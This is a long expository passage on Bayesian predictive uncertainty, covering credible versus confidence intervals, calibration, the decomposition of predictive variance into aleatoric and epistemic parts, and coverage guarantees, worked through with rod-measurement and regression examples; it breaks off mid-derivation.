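# Predictive uncertainty from Bayesian models and when it can be trusted

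## Posteriors, predictions and what it means to trust a variance

Bayesian statistics is a way of learning from data in which every unknown quantity has a probability distribution. Gelman, Carlin and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Data Analysis*, the standard textbook, describe it as fitting a probability model to data and reporting the result as a distribution, both for the model's parameters and for things nobody has observed yet, such as the next measurement. A prediction in this form comes with its own error bar. A chemist gets a molecule's energy and also a variance, the expected squared distance between the outcome and the prediction. (The square root of the variance is the standard deviation.)

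People act on these variances, so it matters where they come from. The model computes them from the modeller's prior assumptions, the assumed measurement noise, and the data. If the assumptions are wrong, the calculation still returns a variance that looks no different from a reliable one.

### From prior to prediction

Suppose a machine cuts metal rods that are meant to be 100 mm long. The operator knows from experience that their true lengths follow a normal distribution around 100 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm. He measures one rod with a gauge whose errors also have a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the gauge reads 102 mm. How long is the rod?

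The operator's knowledge before the measurement is the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the reading under each possible length: a reading of 102 is quite probable for a rod of 101.5 mm and very improbable for one of 97 mm. The posterior is the distribution over lengths once the reading is in. Bayes' rule connects them. In words, the posterior probability of a value is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood. In symbols, with θ for the unknown and y for the data:

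$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)}{\int p(\theta')\,p(y \mid \theta')\,d\theta'}$$

The denominator is the probability of the data averaged over the prior, and it makes the posterior add up to one. For the rod, the posterior is normal with mean 101 mm and variance 0.5. The reading and the prior are equally precise, so the posterior mean is halfway between the reading and the prior mean.

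Now the operator wants to predict a second reading of the same rod. He needs the posterior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of a new observation averaged over the posterior:

$$p(\tilde{y} \mid y) = \int p(\tilde{y} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta$$

To predict the second reading, we average the forecasts from each possible length, weighting each by that length's posterior probability. The result is normal with mean 101 and variance 1.5, of which 1 comes from the gauge and 0.5 from not knowing the length.

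A shortcut is to pick the best-fit length, 101 mm, and predict as if it were certain, which gives a variance of 1. The 95% interval for the second reading then runs from 99.0 to 103.0, but it will contain the reading only about 89% of the time, even if every assumption is true. The interval is too narrow because it ignores the other lengths that would have fitted nearly as well. The averaged prediction accounts for them and gives an interval of 98.6 to 103.4, which does contain the reading 95% of the time.

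*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes the shortcut as Bayesian averaging with a very crude posterior that puts all its probability on a single parameter setting. The shortcut is sometimes adequate. After 100 readings of the rod, the posterior variance is about 0.01, and its prediction is practically identical to the full Bayesian average. Averaging matters when the data are consistent with many different parameter settings, which Wilson and Izmailov argue is usually the case for modern neural networks.

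### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

A credible interval contains a stated share of the posterior probability. For the rod, the central 95% credible interval runs from 99.6 to 102.4 mm. It differs from the confidence interval, which most users of statistics know. The confidence interval for the same reading runs from 100.0 to 104.0 mm and does not use the prior.

Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, define a 95% confidence interval as one generated by a procedure that, over repeated samples, has a 95% probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. Because this probability describes the procedure, it does not follow that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Nearly everyone reads it that way, though, and the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant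 results, and confidence intervals* found the misreading in every population studied, including experienced researchers.

A procedure's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value over repeated data sets. Over all the rods the machine cuts, the operator's 95% credible intervals contain the true length 95% of the time. Over rods that are 103 mm long, they contain it only about 41% of the time, because the prior pulls every estimate towards 100 mm. 95% confidence intervals would contain the true length 95% of the time for those rods too.

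Despite this advantage, confidence intervals can go badly wrong on particular data sets. Morey and colleagues give the example of a lost submersible ten metres long, with a rescue hatch at its midpoint. Rescuers must locate the hatch from two bubbles that rise from random points along the hull. The stretch between the bubbles is a valid 50% confidence interval, since half the time the bubbles come up on opposite sides of the hatch. But if they surface half a metre apart, the hatch could lie anywhere in a stretch of 9.5 metres, and the half-metre interval contains it only about 5% of the time. If they surface nine metres apart, the interval is certain to contain the hatch. The 50% is an average over all spacings, although the rescuers can see which spacing they have. A 50% credible interval from a flat prior (one that treats all locations as equally probable) contains the hatch 50% of the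 time at every spacing.

In many everyday cases, the confidence interval and the credible interval agree. Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, takes a measurement of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2. The usual 95% confidence interval is 0.1 to 0.9, which is also very nearly the 95% credible interval if the prior is close to flat around the measurement. On this account, people who misread a confidence interval as a credible interval are assuming a flat prior without noticing. Stephens considers that assumption poor wherever there is reason to expect a value close to zero.

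### When no parameter value is right

The discussion of the operator's credible intervals took his assumptions as true. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if some parameter value makes it identical to the process that produced the data, and misspecified otherwise. Jewson thinks that the assumptions behind Bayes' rule almost never hold exactly, and that in models with a fixed number of parameters, a wrong likelihood is generally a worse problem than a wrong prior, because more data reduce the prior's influence but do not correct the likelihood.

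To say how wrong a model is, statisticians mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another, counted in expected log-probability lost. If g is the true distribution of an observation and the model with parameter θ assigns it p(y | θ), then

$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim g}\big[\log g(y) - \log p(y \mid \theta)\big]$$

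The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The first term does not involve θ, so the value of θ that minimizes the divergence also maximizes the average log-probability of new data. This value is called the pseudo-true parameter, and under fairly general conditions the posterior concentrates around it as data accumulate.

Suppose the gauge is worse than the operator believes, with errors of standard deviation 2 mm. No length θ makes his model right, since every version of it has the wrong spread. The pseudo-true parameter is still the rod's real length, where the divergence is about 0.81 per reading. The best-fitting length is therefore correct, but the model overstates the precision of the estimates. After one reading, their mean squared error is 1.25, while the posterior variance is 0.5. That variance doesn't depend on the reading, so even a reading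 of 140 mm, which ought to make anyone suspect the gauge, moves the posterior mean to 120 mm and leaves the variance at 0.5. In other problems, even the best-fitting parameter gives poor predictions. For example, the closest straight line to a curve is wrong at nearly every input.

### Models of functions

The rod example has one unknown number, but in most applications the unknown is a function that maps inputs to outcomes, where the inputs might be the features of a molecule or a patient.

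A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel gives the covariance between the values at any two inputs. This covariance is usually larger for inputs that are closer together, so an observation narrows the posterior nearby and has little effect far away.

A neural network is a function made of layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. An optimiser adjusts the weights, often millions of them, to fit the data. A Bayesian neural network has a prior over the weights and averages its predictions over the posterior. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so, as *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, practitioners approximate it with a sample of weight settings and often make only part of the network Bayesian.

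### Four meanings of trust

A user who asks whether a model's variances can be trusted may have any of these in mind:

1. The stated intervals contain the outcome at the stated rate, averaged over all the cases the model meets.
2. They do so for each kind of input, for young patients as well as old ones.
3. Predictions with larger variances have larger errors.
4. The variance rises where the model has not been tested.

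Calibration is the general word for agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, calls a method calibrated if events declared to have probability p occur with relative frequency p. This is a weak requirement when applied to all cases together.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates the weakness with an example. Each day, the state of the atmosphere, μ, is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the day's outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One forecaster ignores the state and every day forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. This matches the long-run distribution of outcomes, so the forecaster's 95% intervals, which extend 2.77 either side of zero, contain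 95% of outcomes in the long run.

The forecast is not reliable in any other sense. Its intervals contain the outcome more than 99% of the time when μ is 0, but only 78% of the time when μ is 2. The expected squared error rises from 1 to 5 between these two cases, while the stated variance is 2 in both, so the variance can't be used to tell which forecasts to doubt. If μ reached 6, far outside the recorded range, the forecast would still have a variance of 2 and its interval would almost certainly miss the outcome.

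A Bayesian model with an unknown mean and variance, and no input describing the atmosphere, will also converge on this forecast if it is given a long record of outcomes. It is even correctly specified as a description of the outcomes alone. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the parallel point that long-run frequencies are always reliable as forecasts but give the user very little information. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery therefore also ask for sharpness, meaning predictive distributions that are as concentrated as possible while remaining calibrated.

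Real models show milder versions of the same problem. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, examined a neural network's predictions of the energies of 13,885 molecules. He divided each error by its stated standard deviation and squared the result. These squares should average 1 if the variances are right on average, and they averaged 0.96. He then sorted the molecules by mass. The stated uncertainties were probably too large for the lighter molecules and slightly too small for the heaviest. When he sorted the same predictions by stated uncertainty, they looked well calibrated except among the 980 molecules with the largest values, where errors tended to exceed the stated uncertainties, though Pernot allows that sparse data might explain this.

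Pernot calls the two finer checks consistency and adaptivity. Consistency means that among predictions with a given stated variance, the mean squared error equals that variance. Adaptivity means that the variances are right at each value of the input features. Neither implies the other, and most validation work in his field tests only consistency. Consistency alone can also be uninformative. The forecaster who always states a variance of 2 satisfies it perfectly, because there is only one stated variance to check. Variances are useful for ranking predictions only if they differ from case to case.

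A patient or doctor would want adaptivity, but a method can guarantee only a limited form of it without strong assumptions about the data. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a clinic whose 95% intervals for a drug's effect are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Some methods guarantee the overall figure while assuming almost nothing about the data, but they cannot guarantee 95% at every value of a continuous input unless their intervals have infinite expected length at almost every value. Requiring 95% only within each group that makes up at least a tenth of the population hardly helps, because the intervals must then be about as wide as ordinary 99.5% intervals.

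A Bayesian model can give a finite variance at every input because it assumes a noise distribution and a prior on how the function behaves between and beyond the observed inputs. These assumptions supply what Barber and colleagues show the data alone cannot, so the variance at a single input is only as reliable as those assumptions.

The dependence is greatest where the model has not been tested. Pernot could sort his molecules by mass because he had reference energies for all of them. For a kind of molecule missing from both the training data and the test data, there are no errors to examine, and good calibration on other molecules is not direct evidence of good calibration on that kind. Distribution shift occurs when the inputs or outcomes met in use differ from those in the training data. A variance that rises under such a shift is better than one that stays flat, but past errors cannot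 show how much it should rise.

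## How a Bayesian model computes a predictive variance

The predictive variance of 1.5 for the second reading of the rod was the sum of 1 from the gauge and 0.5 from not knowing the rod's length. Every Bayesian predictive variance can be split this way.

### The law of total variance

Suppose that if we knew θ, the next outcome would have mean m(θ) and noise variance v(θ). The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so for a known θ the average squared outcome is v(θ) + m(θ)². We don't know θ, so we average this over the posterior and then subtract the square of the overall mean:

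$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y \mid y) = \mathbb{E}[v(\theta)] + \mathbb{E}[m(\theta)^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}[m(\theta)]\big)^2$$

The last two terms are again an average square minus a squared average, which makes them the variance of m(θ) over the posterior. This gives the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y \mid y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid y}[v(\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric part}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta \mid y}[m(\theta)]}_{\text{epistemic part}}$$

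*Measurement Uncertainty* (2024) derives it by the same steps. The aleatoric part ("relating to chance") is the noise variance averaged over the posterior. The epistemic part ("relating to knowledge") is the variance of the predicted mean as θ ranges over the posterior. Some papers use other names. For example, *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) calls them "data uncertainty" and "knowledge uncertainty".

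For n readings of one rod, with gauge variance σ² and prior variance τ², the law gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y \mid y) = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + n\tau^2}$$

*Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance* (Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke, 2026) notes that in well-behaved models with two terms, the aleatoric part usually settles at a constant while the epistemic part shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

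The model calculates both parts under its own assumptions. For the gauge that is noisier than the operator believes, the aleatoric part is still 1, although the real noise variance is 4.

### A regression worked by hand

Take the simplest model of a function, a straight line through the origin. The outcome at input x is y = wx + noise, where the noise variance is 1 and the slope w has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. We observe outcomes y₁ at input 1 and y₂ at input 2. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and taking logarithms gives, up to a constant,

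$$-\tfrac12\left[w^2 + (y_1 - w)^2 + (y_2 - 2w)^2\right]$$

The coefficients of w² in the three squares are 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 6. The terms in w are therefore −½[6w² − 2w(y₁ + 2y₂)]. Up to a constant, this is the logarithm of a normal density with mean (y₁ + 2y₂)/6 and variance 1/6.

To predict the outcome at a new input x, we multiply the slope by x, which multiplies its variance by x². Adding the noise gives a predictive variance of

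$$1 + \frac{x^2}{6}$$

The predictive variance is 1.17 at x = 1 and 17.7 at x = 10. Nearly all of the variance at x = 10 is epistemic, because a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the line's height that far from the origin.

The outcomes y₁ and y₂ do not appear in this formula. The posterior mean of the slope is 0.83 if they are 1 and 2, and 1.5 if they are 1 and 4, but the variance is the same. Suppose they are 10 and −5. The posterior mean of the slope is then 0, so the fitted line misses the observations by ten and five noise standard deviations. The predictive variance at x = 1 is still 1.17, and the 95% interval there runs from −2.1 to 2.1, even though the one observation at that input was 10.

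Because of this independence, someone planning an experiment can calculate the variance before measuring anything. A third observation at input 3 would reduce the predictive variance at x = 10 from 17.7 to 7.7, while a repeat at input 1 would reduce it only to 15.3.

The drawback is that the variance does not reflect whether the model is right. The outcomes 10 and −5 are extremely improbable under these assumptions, so the denominator of Bayes' rule is tiny. But it cancels out when we compute the posterior, so it has no effect on the prediction. If the true function were a curve, the formula would still give 1 + x²/6.

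### The same property in Gaussian processes

For a Gaussian process, let K be the matrix of kernel values between the observed inputs, k∗ the vector of kernel values between the new input x and the observed ones, and σ² the noise variance. The predictive distribution for a new outcome is normal, with

$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

$$\text{variance} = \sigma^2 + k(x,x) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} k_*$$

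*A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression* (Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen, 2005) gives these formulas for the underlying function, without the added σ², and for a prior with mean zero. The term k(x, x) is the prior variance of the function at x. The subtracted term is how much the observations reduce that variance. It depends on where the observations were made, not on their values y, which appear only in the mean.

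The straight line is the special case with kernel k(x, x′) = xx′. For the same two inputs, the prior variance is x² and the subtracted term is 5x²/6, which leaves the x²/6 we found by hand.

Suppose instead that the function has a prior variance of 1 everywhere and we make a single observation with noise variance 0.1. The function's variance falls from 1 to 0.26 where the kernel gives a correlation of 0.9 with the observed input, but only to 0.99 where the correlation is 0.1. The kernel determines which inputs count as close, so it controls how fast the variance grows away from the data.

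If the kernel and noise variance are fixed, a new observation never increases the predictive variance, however far it is from the prediction. Users often tune these hyperparameters on the observed outcomes, in which case the outcomes affect the variance, but only through the tuned values.

### When the noise variance is unknown

A modeller can also give the noise variance a prior and infer it along with the slope. Suppose its prior is an inverse-gamma distribution (a standard choice for variances) with shape 2 and scale 1, so that its prior mean is 1, and suppose the slope's prior variance equals the noise variance. The predictive variance for the regression is then

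$$s^2\left(1 + \frac{x^2}{6}\right), \qquad s^2 = \frac{1 + R/2}{2}, \qquad R = y_1^2 + y_2^2 - \frac{(y_1 + 2y_2)^2}{6}$$

Here s² is the posterior mean of the noise variance. R is the smallest possible sum of the three squares in the earlier calculation, so it is large when no plausible slope fits the data.

| Outcomes at inputs 1 and 2 | Posterior mean slope | Variance at x = 1, noise known | Variance at x = 10, noise known | Variance at x = 1, noise inferred | Variance at x = 10, noise inferred |
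|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 17.7 | 0.83 | 12.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 1.5 | 1.17 | 17.7 | 1.60 | 24.3 |
| 10 and −5 | 0 | 1.17 | 17.7 | 37.0 | 561 |

The predictive variance now depends heavily on the outcomes. Chaudhuri and colleagues derive a formula with the same structure for repeated measurements of one quantity. It is the product of a factor that depends on the outcomes and a factor that depends only on the number of measurements and the prior.

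But the outcomes only scale the predictive variance by the same factor at every input. In every row of the table, the variance at x = 10 is about 15 times the variance at x = 1. A bad fit at one input therefore widens the intervals everywhere in the same proportion, so their widths don't show where the model went wrong. The scaling is exact because the slope's prior variance is proportional to the noise variance. If the slope and the noise variance have separate priors, the fitted slope depends on the noise variance, and uncertainty about the noise adds to the uncertainty about the slope.

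Outcomes also enter the variance when the noise depends on the quantity being predicted, as it does for counts. A Poisson distribution, the usual model for the number of events in a period, has a variance equal to its mean. If the mean has a gamma prior with parameters α and β, and n observed counts add up to s, the predictive variance in Chaudhuri and colleagues' derivation is

$$\frac{\alpha + s}{\beta + n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta + n}\right)$$

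With α = β = 1 and four counts that add up to 44, the predictive variance is 10.8. It depends only on the total of the four counts, so it is the same for 11, 11, 11 and 11 as for 0, 0, 0 and 44. The second list gives good reason to doubt that the counts came from a Poisson distribution with a constant mean.

### Predicting categories

When the outcome is a category, such as rain or no rain, machine-learning researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. The entropy of a distribution is the average of −log₂ p over its outcomes. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The entropy of the posterior predictive distribution also splits in two:

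$$\underbrace{H\big[p(\tilde y \mid y)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid y}\big[H[p(\tilde y \mid \theta)]\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(\tilde y; \theta \mid y)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which credits the approach to Depeweg and colleagues, explains why we treat the expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. Once we fix θ, no epistemic uncertainty is left, so the remaining entropy must come from chance. Since we don't know θ, we average this entropy over the posterior. The mutual information is how much we would learn about θ, on average, by seeing the outcome. It is zero if every plausible θ gives the same probabilities.

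*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the distinction with a weather forecaster, who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may have a best estimate of 20% that is very uncertain for lack of data. Suppose two forecasters both announce a 50% chance of rain. Anna is sure that the chance is 50%, while Ben thinks it is either 1% or 99% and can't tell which. Both forecasts have a total entropy of 1 bit. All of Anna's is expected entropy, while Ben's consists of 0.08 bits of expected entropy and 0.92 bits of mutual information. The law of total variance also separates the two cases. If we code rain as 1 and no rain as 0, both forecasts have a predictive variance of 0.25, which is entirely aleatoric for Anna and 96% epistemic for Ben.

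*Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) still uses this split, but replaces the posterior averages with plain averages over a finite set of predictions.

### The dispute over the two parts

The two identities hold for any model, but researchers disagree about what their parts mean. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part of the total and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part. Critics argue that this idea is too vague and that the usual formulas don't measure it.

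Which uncertainty is irreducible depends on what the modeller measures. *JUCAL* (2026) acknowledges many points of view on these terms, but holds that aleatoric uncertainty can be reduced by measuring additional features and not by collecting more observations of the same kind. The forecaster who ignored the state of the atmosphere had a predictive variance of 2, all of it aleatoric once the record was long enough. A forecaster who measures the state has a variance of 1. The weather is equally random in both cases, so half of the first forecaster's aleatoric variance came from ignorance of the state, which the model had no way to represent.

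Even with the inputs settled, the formulas can give strange answers. Suppose a third forecaster, Clara, has no idea what the chance of rain is and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her total entropy is 1 bit, made up of 0.72 bits of expected entropy and 0.28 bits of mutual information. Most of her uncertainty therefore counts as aleatoric, although she knows nothing about the chance. If the true chance is 1%, unlimited data would leave her with an entropy of 0.08 bits, far below the 0.72 bits counted as aleatoric.

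Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that expected entropy and mutual information have incoherent properties as measures of the two kinds of uncertainty. They also question whether total uncertainty should be the sum of the two, and report computer vision experiments that support their concerns. Some later work keeps the distinction but changes the measures. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) measures uncertainty separately for each label. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) builds its measures from proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster minimizes on average by stating honest probabilities.

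*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues for dropping the distinction because researchers use the two words for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" has referred to the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the expected entropy, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. These can coincide in special cases but generally differ. In the paper's analysis, the expected entropy is only an estimate of that remaining entropy, and the mutual information is only an estimate of how far the entropy would fall. Clara's 0.72 is therefore a reasonable forecast, given what she believes, but it doesn't measure how random the weather is.

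Bickford Smith and colleagues tested how well the mutual information estimates the reduction in entropy that actually follows from more data. They used models simple enough for exact calculation and certain to converge to the truth eventually. With few observations, the estimate could be far off, but the error disappeared as the data grew. The split is therefore least accurate when data are scarce, which is when users most want to know whether more would help. The mutual information was better at estimating how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters. They think this may explain why it works well for choosing which data to collect.

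Their replacement starts from a decision and a loss function. Uncertainty is the loss a person expects from the action that looks best given their beliefs. This is the variance if the loss is squared error, and the entropy if the loss is the negative log-probability of the outcome. The reducible part is how much this uncertainty would fall, on average, after unlimited new data. It depends on which data the person collects, so a model and a posterior alone don't determine it. They recommend estimating the reduction from a finite batch instead, since nobody has unlimited data.

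Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) also object, in *DEUP*, that posterior variance leaves out part of our ignorance. In a misspecified model, the epistemic variance can be almost zero where the prediction is wrong. They define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the expected loss of a prediction minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve at that input. Under squared error, this is the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean. By this definition, the straight line fitted to the outcomes 10 and −5 could have a very large epistemic uncertainty at x = 1, although the posterior variance of its mean there is 0.17.

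Excess risk is closer to what a user wants to know, but a model can't compute it from its own posterior. Lahlou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first one's errors and subtract an estimate of the noise, which works only if there are errors to learn from. The epistemic part in the law of total variance measures only the disagreement among functions that are plausible under the posterior, and it is informative about the real error only if one of those functions is close to the truth.

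### Models with several components

Many models have more than two sources of uncertainty. Suppose the operator is also unsure how the machine is set. The average length of the machine's rods has a normal prior with mean 100 mm and variance 1, and individual rods vary around that average with variance 1. After one reading of a rod, the predictive variance for a second reading is 1.67. The law of total variance, applied first over the machine's setting and then over the rod's length given that setting, divides this into 1 from the gauge, 0.5 from the rod's length and 0.17 from the setting.

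Starting with the rod's length gives a different answer. Once we know the length, the setting gives no further information about the next reading, so the gauge contributes 1, the length contributes 0.67 and the setting contributes nothing. Both calculations are correct, because the amount of variance we attribute to the setting depends on the order in which we consider the variables.

Chaudhuri and colleagues work out these decompositions for models with any number of components. For two components, V₁ and V₂, and data D, the general form is

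$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y \mid D) = \mathbb{E}_{V_1}\mathbb{E}_{V_2 \mid V_1}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y \mid V_1, V_2, D)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{V_1}\mathrm{Var}_{V_2 \mid V_1}\big[\mathbb{E}(\tilde y \mid V_1, V_2, D)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_{V_1}\big[\mathbb{E}(\tilde y \mid V_1, D)\big]$$

where every average and variance over V₁ and V₂ uses their posterior. The noise term is the same in either order, but the other two can change. The total never does, which Dustin and Clarke (2024), in *A Conservation Law for Posterior Predictive Variance*, describe as a conservation law. Chaudhuri and colleagues also prove when a zero term in one ordering implies a zero term in another, which helps a modeller to decide whether a component can be left out.

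Decomposing the predictive variance is meant to show what makes a prediction interval wide. In *Testing for the Important Components of Posterior Predictive Variance* (2022), Dustin and Clarke test which terms matter, aiming for the narrowest intervals whose coverage is still close to the stated level. The decomposition can't establish that coverage because it only divides up the variance the model computes, and Chaudhuri and colleagues explicitly set calibration aside.

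The choice of model can also be a component of the predictive variance. An earlier draft by Chaudhuri and colleagues revisits Draper's 1995 analysis of the Challenger space shuttle, which was lost after the seals in a booster rocket failed on a cold morning. Draper used data from 23 earlier flights to estimate the probability of seal damage at 31°F, and averaged over six models that differed in their explanatory variables and in the curve relating them to damage. The variance of that probability was 0.0473, of which 0.0338 came from uncertainty within the models and 0.0135 from disagreement between them. An analyst who used only one model would have left out the disagreement, which was more than a quarter of the total.

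Separating the components also shows which data would reduce the predictive variance. The same draft includes a model in which each outcome is the sum of a row effect, a column effect and noise. The rows could be hospitals and the columns years, with two years of results for each hospital. Suppose the hospital effects and the year effects each have a prior variance of 2, and the noise variance is 1. As the number of hospitals grows without limit, the uncertainty about the year effects disappears, but the predictive variance for a given hospital falls only to 1.4. Of this, 1 is noise and 0.4 is epistemic uncertainty about that hospital's own effect. Data from other hospitals can't reduce that 0.4, but more years of results from the same hospital would.

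## What is guaranteed when the model is right

All these calculations assume that the prior and the likelihood are correct. If they are, the resulting intervals have a guarantee that takes only a few lines to prove.

### Coverage averaged over the prior

Suppose that nature draws a parameter θ from the prior and then draws the data y from the likelihood. We can write the probability density of the resulting pair in two ways:

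$$p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta) = p(y)\,p(\theta \mid y)$$

Let C(y) be the 95% credible interval for data y. By definition, the posterior probability inside it is 0.95 for every y. The probability that the interval contains the parameter is therefore

$$P(\theta \in C(y)) = \int p(y)\left[\int_{C(y)} p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta\right]dy = \int p(y)\times 0.95\,dy = 0.95$$

The proof holds for any number of observations and doesn't assume normal distributions. It also holds with the next outcome in place of θ, so 95% prediction intervals contain the next outcome 95% of the time.

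The guarantee is an average over the prior. Take a parameter with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 1, and one observation y with noise variance 1. (This is the rod example, with lengths measured from 100 mm.) The 95% credible interval is y/2 ± 1.39, and its coverage depends on the true value:

| True value | Coverage, 1 observation | Coverage, 10 observations | Coverage, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
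| 0 | 99.4% | 96.0% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 86.5% | 94.1% |

With one observation, coverage is above 95% for true values within about 1.13 of zero, which make up 74% of draws from the prior. It is below 95% for the other 26%, and the average over all draws is exactly 95%.

The average is right only if the true values have the prior's distribution. If their standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the same intervals would contain them 78% of the time. With 100 observations of each value, coverage would rise to 94.7%.

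The inner integral in the proof equals 0.95 for each data set, so the guarantee also holds among cases with the same data. Among cases where the observation was 3, for example, the 95% credible interval, 0.11 to 2.89, contains the true value 95% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.04 to 4.96, contains it only 74% of the time, because an observation as high as 3 is usually partly due to luck. When the prior is correct, credible intervals therefore keep their 95% coverage even if a user singles out striking results.

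### Averaging over the posterior

A prior can be so broad that most parameter values drawn from it produce data nothing like the observed data. An analyst might therefore test the intervals on values drawn from the posterior, which the data support. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) shows that the intervals are then miscalibrated even when every calculation is exact.

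Suppose the observation in the example was 3, so the posterior is normal with mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. The analyst repeatedly draws a parameter from this posterior, simulates a new observation from it, and computes a 95% credible interval from the new observation and the original prior. The drawn parameters and the new observations both average 1.5, but the original prior pulls each new estimate halfway to zero, so the estimates average 0.75. According to the formula Cai and colleagues derive, the intervals contain the drawn parameter only 85% of the time, compared with about 98% if the original observation was 0.

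Neither figure shows a fault in the original interval. The simulated parameters come from the posterior, but the intervals are calculated as if they came from the prior, so the proof above does not apply. "Correcting" the discrepancy would make the interval worse. For an observation of 3, the correction moves the estimate from 1.5 to 2.25 and reduces its standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.61. The corrected "95%" interval contains less than three quarters of the true posterior probability.

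Cai and colleagues think posterior averaging could still work for hierarchical models, in which many groups have their own parameters drawn from a common distribution. If there are enough groups to estimate that distribution precisely, the posterior draws for all the groups together closely resemble draws from the correct prior. Averaging over the prior is always valid when the computation is exact, and simulation-based calibration uses this fact to test the computation.

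### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

In every row of the table, coverage approaches 95% as the observations accumulate. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains why, and it covers far more than normal models. Nickl (2015), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, gives a formal statement. If θ₀ is the true value, n the number of observations and θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate (the parameter value that makes the data most probable), then for large n the posterior is approximately

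$$\theta \mid y \;\approx\; N\!\left(\hat\theta,\; \frac{I(\theta_0)^{-1}}{n}\right)$$

Here I(θ₀) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood of a typical observation peaks. Over repeated data sets, the estimate itself varies around the truth with the same variance:

$$\hat\theta \;\approx\; N\!\left(\theta_0,\; \frac{I(\theta_0)^{-1}}{n}\right)$$

The posterior is therefore spread around the estimate as widely as the estimate varies around the true value from one data set to another. A 95% credible interval then contains the true value in 95% of data sets, whatever that value is, which makes it a 95% confidence interval as well.

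The theorem requires a fixed, finite number of parameters, a correct model and a large sample (*Accuracy of Gaussian approximation in nonparametric Bernstein -- von Mises Theorem*, 2019). The likelihood must also change smoothly with the parameters, and the prior must not rule out the region around the true parameter values. Under these conditions, the logarithm of the likelihood is close to a parabola near its peak, which makes the posterior nearly normal. The likelihood's peak narrows in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. A continuous prior is almost flat over such a narrow range, so it has almost no effect on the posterior.

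Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. With a flat prior on the probability of heads, the posterior has mean 0.598 and standard deviation 0.0483, close to the classical estimate of 0.600 and its standard error of 0.0490.

With a wrong model, the posterior usually still becomes normal, but, as Jewson explains, its variance no longer matches the variance of the estimate.

### Infinitely many parameters

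The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not cover a Gaussian process prior on functions, because such a prior has infinitely many unknowns. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, shows that the theorem's conclusion can then fail even in a very simple case.

Think of a function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, with coefficients β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on. We observe each coefficient with independent noise of variance 1/n, as if we had averaged n measurements. The prior makes the coefficients independent and normal with mean 0, and gives the i-th a variance of 1/i². Up to a constant, this is the prior for Brownian motion, a continuous but very jagged random path. The posterior mean of each coefficient is its observed value multiplied by

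$$\frac{n}{n + i^2}$$

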